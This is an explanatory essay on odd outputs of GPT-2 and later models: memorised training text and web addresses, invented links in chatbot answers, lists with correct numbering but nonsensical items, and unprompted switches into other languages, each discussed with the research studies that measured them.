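| Licences, terms of use, copyright notices | 54 | Configuration files | 30 |
| Lists of named items | 54 | Religious texts | 25 |
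| Forum or wiki entries | 53 | Pseudonyms | 15 |
| Working web addresses | 50 | Donald Trump's tweets and quotes | 12 |
| Names of individuals outside the news | 46 | Web forms and menus | 11 |
| Promotional content | 45 | Technology news | 11 |
| Random strings | 35 | Lists of numbers | 10 |

The numbers add up to more than 604 because one text can belong to several categories. Many of the 50 web addresses contained random numbers or encoded strings, so it is very unlikely that GPT-2 guessed them. The type of prompt also seems to matter, since a breakdown by prompt attributes 40 addresses to texts that continued web pages and only 7 to texts written without a prompt at ordinary temperature. The three groups in this breakdown add up to 59 addresses, not the 50 in the main table, but the difference between the groups is large.

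Several other categories, namely log files, licences, promotional text and web forms, are boilerplate or close to it. A reader would be surprised to find them in the middle of a story, and they often contain links. WebText had plenty of pasted material. Its twelfth most common source was Pastebin, a site where people post logs and other raw text.

The 604 texts are 0.1% of the 600,000, but this is a minimum, since the team inspected just 1,800. The study also does not show what share of GPT-2's links are memorised, because the researchers picked texts that looked memorised and had no reason to count invented addresses. In ordinary use, GPT-2 copies rather little. Radford and colleagues checked how many of the eight-word sequences in its continuations also occurred in WebText, its training data. The share was below 1% for most continuations, while the median for real pages held back from training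 was 2.6%.

Whether a model reproduces memorised text also depends heavily on what comes before it. Carlini and colleagues found 273 memorised texts that the model had written as continuations of web pages, but could not reliably reproduce any of them from the same short opening. When they supplied everything up to the start of the memorised part, the model reproduced nearly all of them. A model may therefore have memorised a link and still almost never write it after an open-ended prompt.

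### The same links, repeated in one document

Carlini and colleagues used one recovered text to measure how many times a link must appear in GPT-2's training data before the model memorises it. The text came from a single Pastebin page that listed Reddit users who often posted on certain topics, with links to the discussions they had joined. Many users had commented in the same discussions, so some links appeared hundreds of times on the page and others only a few times. As far as the researchers could tell, the links appeared in this exact format nowhere else in WebText.

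The researchers gave three of the GPT-2 models the start of an entry, up to the point where the identifier begins, and drew 10,000 continuations from each. A model passed if it wrote the whole link correctly at least once. This test is generous, because even a link with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear at least once about 63% of the time. For links that a model missed, the researchers made the task easier by supplying the six-character identifier, which left only the title to complete, and by replacing random sampling with a form of beam search.

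The table shows the 13 links for which they print results.

| Times on the page | 1.5B | 355M | 124M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | yes | yes | with help |
| 113 | yes | yes | no |
| 76 | yes | with help | no |
| 72 | yes | no | no |
| 64 | yes | yes | no |
| 56 | yes | yes | no |
| 51 (two links) | yes | with help | no |
| 35 | yes | with help | no |
| 33 | yes | no | no |
| 17 (two links) | no | no | no |
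| 8 | no | no | no |

The largest model wrote every link that occurred 33 times or more and none of the rarer ones. The paper's text says the 355M model wrote half of the links, but the table shows 4 of 13 without help and 4 more with help. The smallest model wrote none without help, but with help it completed the title of the link that occurred 359 times.

The threshold of 33 copies is approximate. No link in the table occurs between 17 and 33 times, so the real limit for these links could be anywhere in that range. The limit also varies with the text. Elsewhere in the study, the largest model reproduced a random string of 87 characters that occurred only 10 times, all in one document. The 355M model reproduced a link with 56 copies but not one with 72, so frequency isn't the only factor. OpenAI told the researchers that training had gone through WebText about 12 times, which means the model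 was trained on a link with 33 copies roughly 400 times.

Repetition within a document is surprisingly common. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from WebText, but this did not remove links repeated within a single page. Carlini and colleagues also recovered links from leaked emails published by WikiLeaks. The sender may have used such a link only once, but each reply quoted the earlier messages, so the link appeared in the training data dozens of times.

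### Links from the smallest model

The smallest model probably wrote many of the stray links that people noticed in early 2019, and most of its links are probably invented. It couldn't reproduce a link that had occurred 113 times, even when given the identifier, so it is unlikely to have memorised the addresses of ordinary articles, most of which occur once or twice.

This inference is limited because it rests on 13 links from one unusual page. The model could still have memorised addresses that occur thousands of times, such as those in copyright notices or in the footer of a popular site. A model can also memorise only part of an address and produce a real site followed by a page that never existed.

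The effect of size on copying is also less simple than the Reddit test suggests. McCoy and colleagues found no consistent trend among the four GPT-2 models. The largest copied least, but the 355M model copied less than the 774M one. Yet Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a strong link between size and copying. They had nine open models write a billion tokens each and looked for sequences of at least 50 tokens that matched known training text. In every family, the larger models produced a greater number of distinct copied sequences. For RedPajama, the share of copied tokens rose from 0.77% in the 3-billion-parameter model to 1.44% in the 7-billion-parameter one.

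The two results probably differ because McCoy and colleagues mostly counted short sequences of up to ten words, which often match the training data because they are common phrases. A rare link is more like a long sequence, so the second result is the better guide to links.

A program could collect every link in the unrestricted samples OpenAI published from each of the four models and look it up in OpenWebText. If most of the smallest model's links are made up, that model should have the lowest share of matches. Links without a match would need a second check in a web archive, because OpenWebText is not an exact copy of WebText. Counting sites and full addresses separately would also help, since even the smallest model can surely reproduce the names of large news sites.

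### Using links to steer a model

A web address often shows the publisher, date and subject of a page. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) used this in *CTRL* to control what a model writes. Their model, also called CTRL, came from the software company Salesforce and had 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than the largest GPT-2. Its training data included a version of OpenWebText in which every document began with its web address. The model therefore learned to predict a page's text from its address, and a user could make up an address to get text that matched it.

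The printed examples include three made-up CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister, identical except for the year. The model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair for 2007, Barack Obama and David Cameron for 2014, and Donald Trump and Theresa May for 2018. Changing the site also changed the subject of the article. When a CNN address contained the words "star spotted", the model wrote about astronomy, but when the address of an entertainment site contained them, it wrote about an actor out with friends in New York.

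None of these links led to a real article, and the text was unreliable too. The invented address for the Bush story is dated September 2007, but Blair had left office that June. The 2018 article announces a first meeting between Trump and May, who had already met in January 2017. The model wrote the kind of page the link suggested and filled in plausible details.

CTRL also reproduced text that surrounds articles on web pages. Several of its CNN stories contain "JUST WATCHED" and "MUST WATCH", labels from the site's video player, and the printed part of the Obama story contains little else. The model also wrote unrequested links. When Keskar and colleagues gave it the code for a science forum and no prompt, it produced a post about bacteria with a long National Geographic address that contained a date and a few words on the subject.

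OpenAI didn't put web addresses at the start of GPT-2's training documents, so GPT-2 could learn about links only from those in the text. Even so, an address GPT-2 had just written could influence what it wrote next, as in the whale story.

### Training text from a chat model

Further training made memorised text harder to notice in chat models but did not remove it. Nasr and colleagues found that gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, almost never produced training text when they used the methods that had worked on base models. They then found a type of prompt that made it write typical web text instead of replying like a chat assistant. For about $200, they recovered more than ten thousand pieces of training data, including web addresses. The method did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

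Nasr and colleagues argue that the older methods, which found the 604 texts from GPT-2, had recovered far more training text than anyone realised, but that it was hard to check. They used the same approach but searched the training data automatically instead of relying on Google and human readers, and found hundreds of thousands of copied sequences or more from every open model they tested.

### Invented links in chatbot answers

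Chatbots now write links mostly because users want sources. Many can search the web first, so they shouldn't need to invent links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* by checking links from ten systems that had answered research questions using a search engine. Two of these were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report.

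If a link didn't work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old copies of web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classed the link as stale, meaning that the page had once existed. Otherwise, they counted it as invented.

| System | Links | Dead | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
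| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0 |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

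Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented links a lower bound, which is doubtful. The archive is incomplete, and a real page that it never saved counts as invented once the page goes offline, which makes the figures too high. Other errors make them too low, since an invented address can lead to a page that loads normally but shows only a "not found" message.

That second kind of error isn't rare. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026), named after the code a web server sends when a request succeeds, revisited sources that AI systems had cited in an earlier collection of answers. Judged by the server's code alone, 11.8% of the links were dead. The share rose to 16.0% when the count included pages that loaded but contained an error message, a substitute or a placeholder for an unused site.

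The four GPT-4 models together had roughly 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If these models had taken their links from search results, some of the dead ones should have been old pages with archived copies. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models probably wrote the addresses without relying on search results, though they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm it. By contrast, about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had an archived copy, which suggests that it had found real pages through an outdated index.

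Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the other eight systems. But most of those links came from the Gemini agent, and OpenAI's agent invented fewer than most of the ordinary search models. How a system connects its searches to its writing therefore seems to matter more than how many searches it runs. Rao and colleagues guess that an agent working through many pages may blend their addresses into new ones, while a stricter system may cite only pages it has opened.

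All ten systems are from 2025 or earlier. In a second test, the researchers put questions from experts in 32 fields to three models, two of them newer. They found that 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. Of GPT-5.1's links, 18.2% went to Reddit, which blocks many automatic checks. The researchers tried some of these links by hand, found that they worked, and counted all the Reddit links as live. Counting them as dead would raise GPT-5.1's rate to 26.7%.

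Web search can keep a model from inventing links only when the model uses it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 user questions to four newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 825 of them, Grok 4.3 for 766, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584 and GPT-5.3-chat for 140. Unless the user has supplied the link, a model that doesn't search has to produce it from what it learned in training, as GPT-2 did, which is much less reliable. According to Rao and colleagues, Kevin Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that only 40% to 70% of the links in medical answers were valid when models had no search.

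Chatbots invent sources and GPT-2 produced stray links partly because both can generate a likely address token by token without checking that the page exists. GPT-2 wrote a link because it was a plausible next piece of a web page, whereas a chatbot writes one because the user or the instructions call for a source. The chatbot may therefore supply an address even when it has no real one. A stale link instead points to a real page that the system found but that has since disappeared.

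Invented links do more harm in a chatbot's answer, where readers take them as evidence, but they are easier to prevent there. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works and searches the archive if it doesn't. The share of dead links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because sites blocked it, but when the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

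The smaller GPT-5 nano did worse with the same program. It ran the check but kept proposing links that had already failed, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still dead. Allowing a system to cite only pages it has opened would rule out invented addresses regardless of the model's skill, though a real page can still fail to support the claim.

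## Lists with correct numbering and senseless items

Many of GPT-2's lists, like its invented web addresses, were formatted correctly but had the wrong content. The numbers were in order, but the items repeated, were unrelated to the heading or made no sense, like the orcas struck by lightning in one of the whale stories.

### Medals, cakes and anniversaries

Janelle Shane, whose blog AI Weirdness covers the odd output of machine-learning programs, collected several examples in *GPT-2: It can't resist a list*. One is a correctly numbered list of 18 medals that come after "the traditional three". It goes from gold, silver, bronze and iron to "One Life", "One Titan" and "One Death", and later to "Desert Vaccine" and four kinds of "Inorganic Light" plating and spray. Several of these could be video game items, so the model may have switched from sport to games while continuing the list.

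A list of cake ingredients starts with flour, salt and sugar. Number 4 is "Do Not Bartered", and mushrooms, hot sauce and lemonade follow. The thirteenth and last entry, "And of course garnishes!", is worded like the end of a list. Another list, of favourite animals, includes maize, tiger teeth and two entries with giraffes. After the eleventh entry, the model began a second list, of "Aquatic or fleshy aquatic species", and correctly restarted the numbering at 1. This list includes the quoll, a marsupial that lives on land.

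The numbering isn't always right either. A list of wedding anniversary gifts runs to the 30th year but skips the 8th, 26th and 28th, and it contains a "5RD YEAR" and a "21TH YEAR". Copying "th" from the line above would explain the second mistake, since that ending is correct from 4th to 20th but not for 21st.

Shane doesn't give the model size or the decoding rule. The post links to Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could try GPT-2. According to Digital Trends' *Get ready to waste your day with this creepily accurate text-generating A.I*, the site ran the 355M model, so that model probably produced these lists. The smallest model could get even the numbering wrong. In a test from the week of its release, it numbered eight favourite animals 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 3, 4 and 5.

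### Why numbers are easier than items

A model can predict the next number in a list from the last few lines, because 8 follows 7 whatever the list is about. To write a sensible item, it has to interpret the heading, draw on facts about which things fit it, and keep track of which of them the list already contains.

Sampling widens the gap in quality between the numbering and the items. Suppose the model gives the correct next number a probability of 99.9% and gives sensible next items a combined probability of 90%. In a list of 20 entries, pure sampling would get every number right with a probability of 0.999²⁰ ≈ 98%, but would make every item sensible with a probability of only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%. A lower temperature would improve the items, but it would also make the model more likely to repeat them.

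A bad item also influences the items after it. Once "One Life" was in the list of medals, "One Titan" was a reasonable continuation. The numbers don't indicate what kind of item belongs next, since recipes, rankings and instructions all use the same ones. For AI Weirdness' *An AI's idea of a prank*, Shane gave GPT-2 a short list of pranks to extend, and many of the additions resembled recipes or household tips. In one, the reader fills a bathtub with cold water and stirs in a jar of sawdust from the freezer "to add some texture".

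### How a network finds the next number

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) identify some of the parts that do the counting. These are attention heads that turn a member of an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". To test a head, they passed one token through the first block of neurons and then through that head alone, and checked which member of the series the output favoured. A successor head had to favour the correct next member for more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of series, including numbers up to 200, months and letters.

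These heads rely on components that different series share. The network's representations of "2", "32", "second" and "February", for example, all contain one that marks a position ending in 2. When Gould and colleagues subtracted the component for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth". This calculation needs only a token from the series, so it works equally well whether the line above contains "Silver" or "Desert Vaccine".

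The heads also favour numbers that are too high over numbers that are too low. That would fit the anniversary list, which skips years but never goes back, though not the smallest model's list of animals, where 3 follows 5.

To test whether successor heads matter in real lists, the team collected 64 passages in which the next token was the next number or letter of a list, then replaced each head's direct contribution with its average. In all 64 cases, replacing the successor head's contribution lowered the correct token's score the most. This is strong evidence for Pythia-1.4B, the model they used, but weaker evidence for GPT-2. Some GPT-2 models have successor heads, but GPT-2 Large has none that meets the definition, so it must number its lists in some other way.

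In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) tested the smallest GPT-2 on short sentences that contained a series. In one prompt, someone buys ham "in 2", egg "in 3" and bread "in 4", and the text ends where the number for steak should come. Other prompts used number words or months. The researchers removed parts of the network one by one and kept those the model needed to continue each kind of series, which left a circuit for each kind.

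They measured how far the model's score for the correct answer (here 5) exceeded its score for the last member already given (4). The table shows how much this margin shrank when they removed one head from the circuit. In each head's name, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from 0.

| Head | Apparent role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
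| 0.1 | – | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 1.5 | Links tokens of the same type | 28% | 19% | – |
| 4.4 | Links neighbours in the correct order | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | Brings the series to the end of the text | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | Favours the next member | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Head 4.4 links months that appear in order but not numerals in random order. Head 9.1 attends almost entirely to the last member of the series and behaves like a successor head. But the correct answer usually emerged only after the block of neurons in the same layer, and removing that block reduced the margin by more than 90%. Lan and colleagues conclude that these neurons are mainly responsible for the correct answer and that head 9.1 may only strengthen the result or act as a backup.

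Buying steak "in 5" makes no sense, but the model continued the series anyway, just as it kept numbering medals that don't exist. The experiment doesn't show how often the smallest GPT-2 counts correctly, because the researchers kept only prompts where the right answer was at least twice as probable as the wrong one. When they put random words between the numbers, the model predicted the next number only some of the time, so the surrounding text still affects the prediction, even if it doesn't have to make sense.

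The smallest GPT-2 can also misapply its knowledge of number order. According to *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), it correctly completes a span of years with a later year, but it also predicts larger numbers in some texts that call for smaller ones.

Other models seem to count differently. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models, two with about a billion parameters and one with about a billion active at a time. The models continued short series correctly in 76% to 81% of cases. In two of them, the most likely successor heads attended mainly to the current token, as Gould and colleagues would expect. In Pythia 1B, the most likely successor head gave 91% of its attention to the previous token.

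### Lists recalled from training

Some of GPT-2's lists make sense because the model copied them. The 604 memorised texts from the largest model included 54 lists of named items, such as games, books or countries, usually in alphabetical order, and 10 lists of numbers, such as dates and well-known sequences.

A correct sequence doesn't always show that the model memorised it. GPT-2 readily counted from 1 to 100, which the researchers dismissed as trivial because such text is common. The model may have memorised the whole count or worked out each number from the last. It also produced the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, up to 987.

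Another sequence, which the researchers describe as the squares, reads 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 25, 36. The first five numbers are powers of two, and the last three are consecutive squares. If this isn't a misprint, the model switched from one familiar sequence to another at 16, which belongs to both.

The digits of pi are a better test of memory, since the next digit can't be worked out from the few before it. Given only "3.14159" and greedy decoding, GPT-2 produced the first 25 digits correctly. The prompt "pi is 3.14159" raised this to 799 digits, more than the 500 that a method similar to beam search had found from the bare number. When the prompt also gave the start of e, another mathematical constant, the model reached 824.

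This is probably because a bare 3.14159 occurs in many kinds of text, such as computer code and school exercises, where few more digits follow. The words "pi is" make a page of digits more likely. The wording of the prompt may matter for other lists too. The anniversary list has "Soaps, reapplication and wash cycles" for 25 years, but a different prompt might have produced silver, the traditional gift, which many web pages must mention.

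### Decoding settings that spoil a list

The decoding rule can also damage the format. A common way to prevent loops is to block any pair of tokens from appearing twice. A plain numbered list can keep its format under this rule because the number changes on every line, but a bulleted list can't, because a line break followed by a dash is allowed only once. The anniversary list would also fail, since "YEAR" and the colon after it form the same pair in every entry. When a pair is blocked, the program has to choose a less probable token, whether or not it fits.

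A ban on repeated token pairs can forbid a correct token, but a complaint on Hugging Face's forum, *Text Generation, adding random words, weird linebreaks & symbols at random*, is poor evidence that the ban causes stray commas. A user had combined the ban with greedy decoding in the 355M model, and the answers about collagen, a protein in skin, contained stray commas, some of them alone between blank lines. Another user ran the same code on a question about collagen and got reasonable text. Greedy decoding always gives the same result for the same prompt, so the settings alone probably didn't cause the commas. The first user then reported having made a mistake that had nothing to do with the software.

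AI Weirdness' *A.I.nktober*, in which Shane used a neural network to invent drawing prompts, gives a clearer example of damage from a high temperature. At a temperature of 1.2, the phrases became longer. At 1.4, the network tended to leave out the line breaks, and the separate names became long chains of words. Starting the prompt with three short lines helped. A line break is a token like any other, so enough randomness can remove the list's format as well as its meaning.

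Greedy decoding can keep a list from ending, much as it keeps a loop going. A forum comment on GPT-2, *Have you looked at the NLP tasks they evaluated it on?*, gives the example of a list of numbers in which another comma is always more than 50% likely, so greedy decoding always adds one.

### Long lists in 2025 and 2026

Senseless items remained a problem after GPT-2. Shane later found that GPT-3's lists also "go off the rails", in the words of a summary on AI Weirdness. Recent studies mostly look for errors that are harder to notice, such as missing items, duplicates and wrong totals.

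Counting the items in a short list is now easy for many models. *The Position Curse* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on lists of up to 20 items. The 2-billion-parameter model counted correctly 78% of the time, the 4-billion model 96%, and the 9-billion model 100%. The models still had trouble finding the last few items of a list by position.

Seven chat models did less well at counting list items in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026). Qwen and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma often gave a nearby even number when the list had an odd number of items, while Llama tended to undercount. When a model's answer was wrong, a simple classifier could still read the true count from the network's internal activity in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% for a control. The models had apparently counted the items but failed to output the result.

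Writing a list is harder because a single omission or duplicate spoils it. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested models on passages of about 10,000 tokens, each containing between one and ten hidden records with a city and a score. The models had to list every record once, in order, and then give the total, using greedy decoding and without reasoning first. Qwen3-8B produced a perfect list for 297 of 300 passages, but Gemma-4-E4B did so for only 229.

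Much longer lists caused far more errors. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), models had to copy a list of numbers into a computer program. On average, 63% of the numbers appeared in the program when the list had 100 entries, 16% when it had 300, and 7% when it had 500. No model copied a list of 300 or 500 without error. Results varied widely between models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b copied the 100-entry lists perfectly every time. At 500 entries, several models left out every number in more than half of their attempts, which looks more like a failure to write out the list at all than a gradual loss of place.

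Leading models share this weakness with the older open models that produced some of these results. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested leading models on strings of two symbols and on converting lists in the programming language Python. Accuracy fell for every model as the input grew longer. It also fell when strings of the same length contained more copies of a short pattern, with small random changes. Long lists often contain near-identical stretches, where a model can easily lose its place.

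*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that a model that lists things in one pass can't reliably tell when the list is complete, so giving it more room to write wouldn't solve the problem. The paper proposes a separate program that sets the order and asks the model for one part at a time.

Visible numbers can help a model keep track of length. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) describes a prompt that makes a model write a text of an exact length by putting a number before every word, counting down to zero. Each number is one less than the last, so the model doesn't need a separate count of the words left. Models can also track length to some extent without written numbers. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identifies three attention heads that respond to the distance left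 before a sentence reaches its target length. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third near the end.

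## Other languages from a model trained on English

OpenAI removed non-English pages from WebText, but the filter missed some foreign passages, and GPT-2 learned from them to translate a little French. Because of these passages, it can also switch languages in the middle of an English text. The switch can begin with one unlikely token, after which the foreign words make more of the same language likely.

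### French that the filter missed

Radford and colleagues tested the largest model on WMT-14, a standard set of sentences with human translations. The prompt contained example translations, and the model used greedy decoding. The usual score for this kind of test is BLEU, which measures how many runs of one to four words the machine's translations share with human ones:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

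Here p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also occur in the human translation, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for runs of two, three and four words. B is 1 unless the machine's translations are shorter than the human ones, in which case it lowers the score. If the lengths match and the human translations contain 40% of the machine's words, 10% of its pairs, 2.5% of its runs of three and 0.625% of its runs of four, the score is 5.

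GPT-2 scored 5 when it translated English into French, slightly worse than a program that replaced each word using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 when it translated French into English, which beat several other systems that had learned without translated sentences but was well below the best such system's 33.5. Radford and colleagues credit the higher score to GPT-2's very good English. A model that recognises only some words of a French sentence can often guess a plausible English one, but it needs to know French grammar and spelling to write French.

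Even these scores surprised the researchers, so they ran a language detector on WebText. It found 10 MB of French, which is 0.025% of the collection and about 500 times less than the French text used in earlier work on translation without translated examples.

Some of the French came with a translation. One page quotes "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and adds the English in brackets. Another quotes a deleted post by a Canadian election candidate in French and then in English. These pages were probably mostly in English, which would explain why the filter for non-English pages missed them. They give a model the same sentence in both languages, along with cues such as "they say in French", which often come just before a change of language.

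### Foreign text in the public copy

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, audited OpenWebText, the public substitute for WebText. They ran a language classifier on every line and counted a line as non-English if the classifier's confidence was above 0.6. They found 18.6 million non-English tokens and 6.4 billion English ones, so about 0.29% of the text was not English. The most common foreign languages were Spanish (3.4 million tokens), German (3.1 million) and French (2.5 million).

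These tokens seem to be ordinary words, since the English text averages about six bytes per token. At that size, 2.5 million French words would take 15 MB, reasonably close to the 10 MB that OpenAI found in the original.

Language classifiers make mistakes, so Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 randomly chosen lines that the classifier had flagged as non-English. Of these, 175 were entirely in another language, 4 mixed English with another language, 2 contained a text and its translation, and 1 was English with foreign names. The classifier had flagged the other 18 by mistake, as 12 were plain English and 6 contained no language.

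The amount of foreign text the classifier missed is harder to estimate. The classifier gives each line a single label, so it will usually count an English sentence with a short French quotation as English. Most of the examples Radford and colleagues printed are of this kind. The audit may therefore have missed much of the text most useful for learning to translate.

### Whether so little French is enough

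Blevins and Zettlemoyer also tested several supposedly English models on other languages. The clearest results came from RoBERTa, which splits text into tokens the same way as GPT-2 and was trained partly on OpenWebText. When RoBERTa predicted hidden words in about 40 languages, its accuracy tended to be higher in languages with more training text (a rank correlation of about 0.67), and similarity to English mattered less.

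This supports the view that RoBERTa learned other languages from non-English text left in its training data. But the result is a correlation, and Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not test GPT-2. They acknowledge that confirming the effect would require retraining a model on text known to be entirely English, which is nearly impossible to collect at this scale.

The 2021 Machine Translation Weekly post *The Surprising Multinguality of Large Language Models* had already discussed leftover foreign text as an explanation, but objected that if a handful of foreign sentences is enough, the model may have learned something from English that also applies to other languages. The post describes an experiment at the University of Groningen in which researchers gave the English GPT-2 a new vocabulary for another language. They first trained only the representations of the new words, then adjusted the rest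 of the network. The results were much better than those of a model trained from scratch.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for the objection. It compares models that other researchers had trained separately, each on a single language. The main models had 125 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2, and each was trained on roughly 1,000 MB of text. In a sample of the training data for the eight non-English models, at most 0.1% of the lines were English, which would be about 1 MB per model.

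The researchers gave pairs of models the same sentences, each model in its own language, and compared their internal representations. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.78 for sentences that were translations of each other and 0.17 when the pairs were shuffled. A single rotation could also approximately map one model's representations onto another's. After this rotation, the closest match to a sentence was its translation 89% of the time.

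Zhou and colleagues then moved facts between models. They gave an English model a prompt about the capital of one country and inserted its rotated representation of that country into a German model that was processing a prompt about another. The German model then gave the first country's capital a higher probability than before in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the inserted representation came from the German model itself and about 50% when random numbers were inserted. They describe this as flipping the prediction, but their measure counts any rise in probability, even if the model's answer stays the same.

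An English model would still need to see some French before it could write any, because no amount of English would teach it that "chien" means dog. The researchers needed about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences to find each rotation, and they tested only the first token of each answer. But the two lines of evidence fit together well. English text probably taught GPT-2 a good deal that also holds for French, so it could learn much more from 10 MB of French than a model trained on that French alone.

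### Building every script from bytes

GPT-2 can also write in scripts it has rarely encountered, because its tokens are built from bytes. In the standard encoding, UTF-8, an English letter takes one byte, an accented letter such as é takes two, and most Chinese characters take three. Radford and colleagues started with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes. They then used byte pair encoding, which merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, and repeated the merge about 50,000 times. If they had started with whole characters, they would have needed more than 130,000 tokens to cover every script before adding any longer ones.

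The text was nearly all English, so most of the new tokens were English words or parts of them. Other languages need more tokens per word. The table combines the audit's counts for OpenWebText with Blevins and Zettlemoyer's measurements of how RoBERTa splits Wikipedia articles.

| Language | Words in OpenWebText | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6.4 billion | 1.32 |
| Spanish | 3.4 million | 1.67 |
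| German | 3.1 million | 2.14 |
| French | 2.5 million | 1.81 |
| Russian | 956,000 | 3.25 |
| Korean | 208,000 | 4.78 |
| Arabic | 154,000 | 3.11 |

Byte-level tokens can represent any text, even if inefficiently. BERT, an earlier model with a different vocabulary, replaced about 60% of the tokens in Korean articles with an "unknown" placeholder.

A GPT-2 token may contain only part of a character, so the model has to write many Chinese characters in two or three pieces. The decoding rule doesn't check that the pieces belong together. If the model produces the first two bytes of a three-byte character and then a space, the result isn't valid text, and most programs display a replacement symbol, often a question mark in a black diamond. A wrong but permitted third byte gives a different character, which a reader who doesn't know the script is unlikely to notice. A sample can also end in the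 middle of a character, because the length limit is set in tokens.

GPT-2 had to learn from examples which bytes go together, and it had few examples in some scripts. The audit found only 30,800 tokens of Chinese in OpenWebText. That count is probably too low if it relied on spaces, which Chinese doesn't put between words.

### Why a change of language lasts

Foreign text tends to come in blocks. Of the 200 lines in the audit, 175 were wholly foreign, so a French word in the training data usually had more French after it. A model that has learned this will give French a much higher probability after a few French words than after English ones. As in a repetition loop, the text already generated makes similar text more likely, but the words don't have to repeat.

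A simple chain with two states, English and foreign, shows how a rare event can still affect a lot of text. Suppose, for illustration, that each English token has a 0.05% chance of being followed by a foreign one, and each foreign token has a 2% chance of being followed by a return to English. The chance of at least one switch within 200 tokens is

1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Once the text has switched, it stays foreign for an average of 1/0.02 = 50 tokens, and about one passage in eight lasts for more than 100. In a very long text, the share of foreign tokens would be

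0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.02) ≈ 2.4%

If the model had a 50% chance of returning to English after each foreign token, it would stay in the other language for two tokens on average, and only 0.1% of its text would be foreign. Readers would see an occasional odd word instead of a paragraph in French.

The chances of switching languages depend on the text and the decoding rule. "As they say in French" makes a switch far more likely, and a closing quotation mark makes a return to English more likely. Greedy decoding switches only when a foreign token is the most probable, and it stays in the foreign language for as long as that remains true. With pure sampling, a single improbable token can start a switch at any point.

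If GPT-2 matched its training data, it would switch languages less often than in the example. Foreign text makes up 0.29% of OpenWebText. If foreign passages still averaged 50 tokens, a switch chance of about 0.006% per token would produce that share, and only about 1% of 200-token texts would change language. This estimate is rough because the audit counted words rather than GPT-2's tokens and some foreign passages are much longer than 50 tokens.

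OpenAI's dataset of unselected output would allow a direct count of how often GPT-2 changed language unprompted. The translation scores don't measure this, because the prompts in that test called for French. A program could identify the language of every line in the unrestricted samples from each model, as Blevins and Zettlemoyer did for OpenWebText, and a person could check a few hundred of the lines flagged as foreign. The real WebText documents in the same dataset would show how much foreign text to expect. If most switches start with an unlikely token, the samples restricted to the 40 most likely tokens should contain fewer of them.

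### Chat models that answer in the wrong language

Chat models make a related mistake when they answer in a language the user didn't ask for. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, call this language confusion. It can affect a whole response, some of its lines or single words. It happens when the model gives the wrong language enough probability for the decoding rule to pick it. Foreign characters in an answer can also have a separate cause, faults in the software that runs the model.

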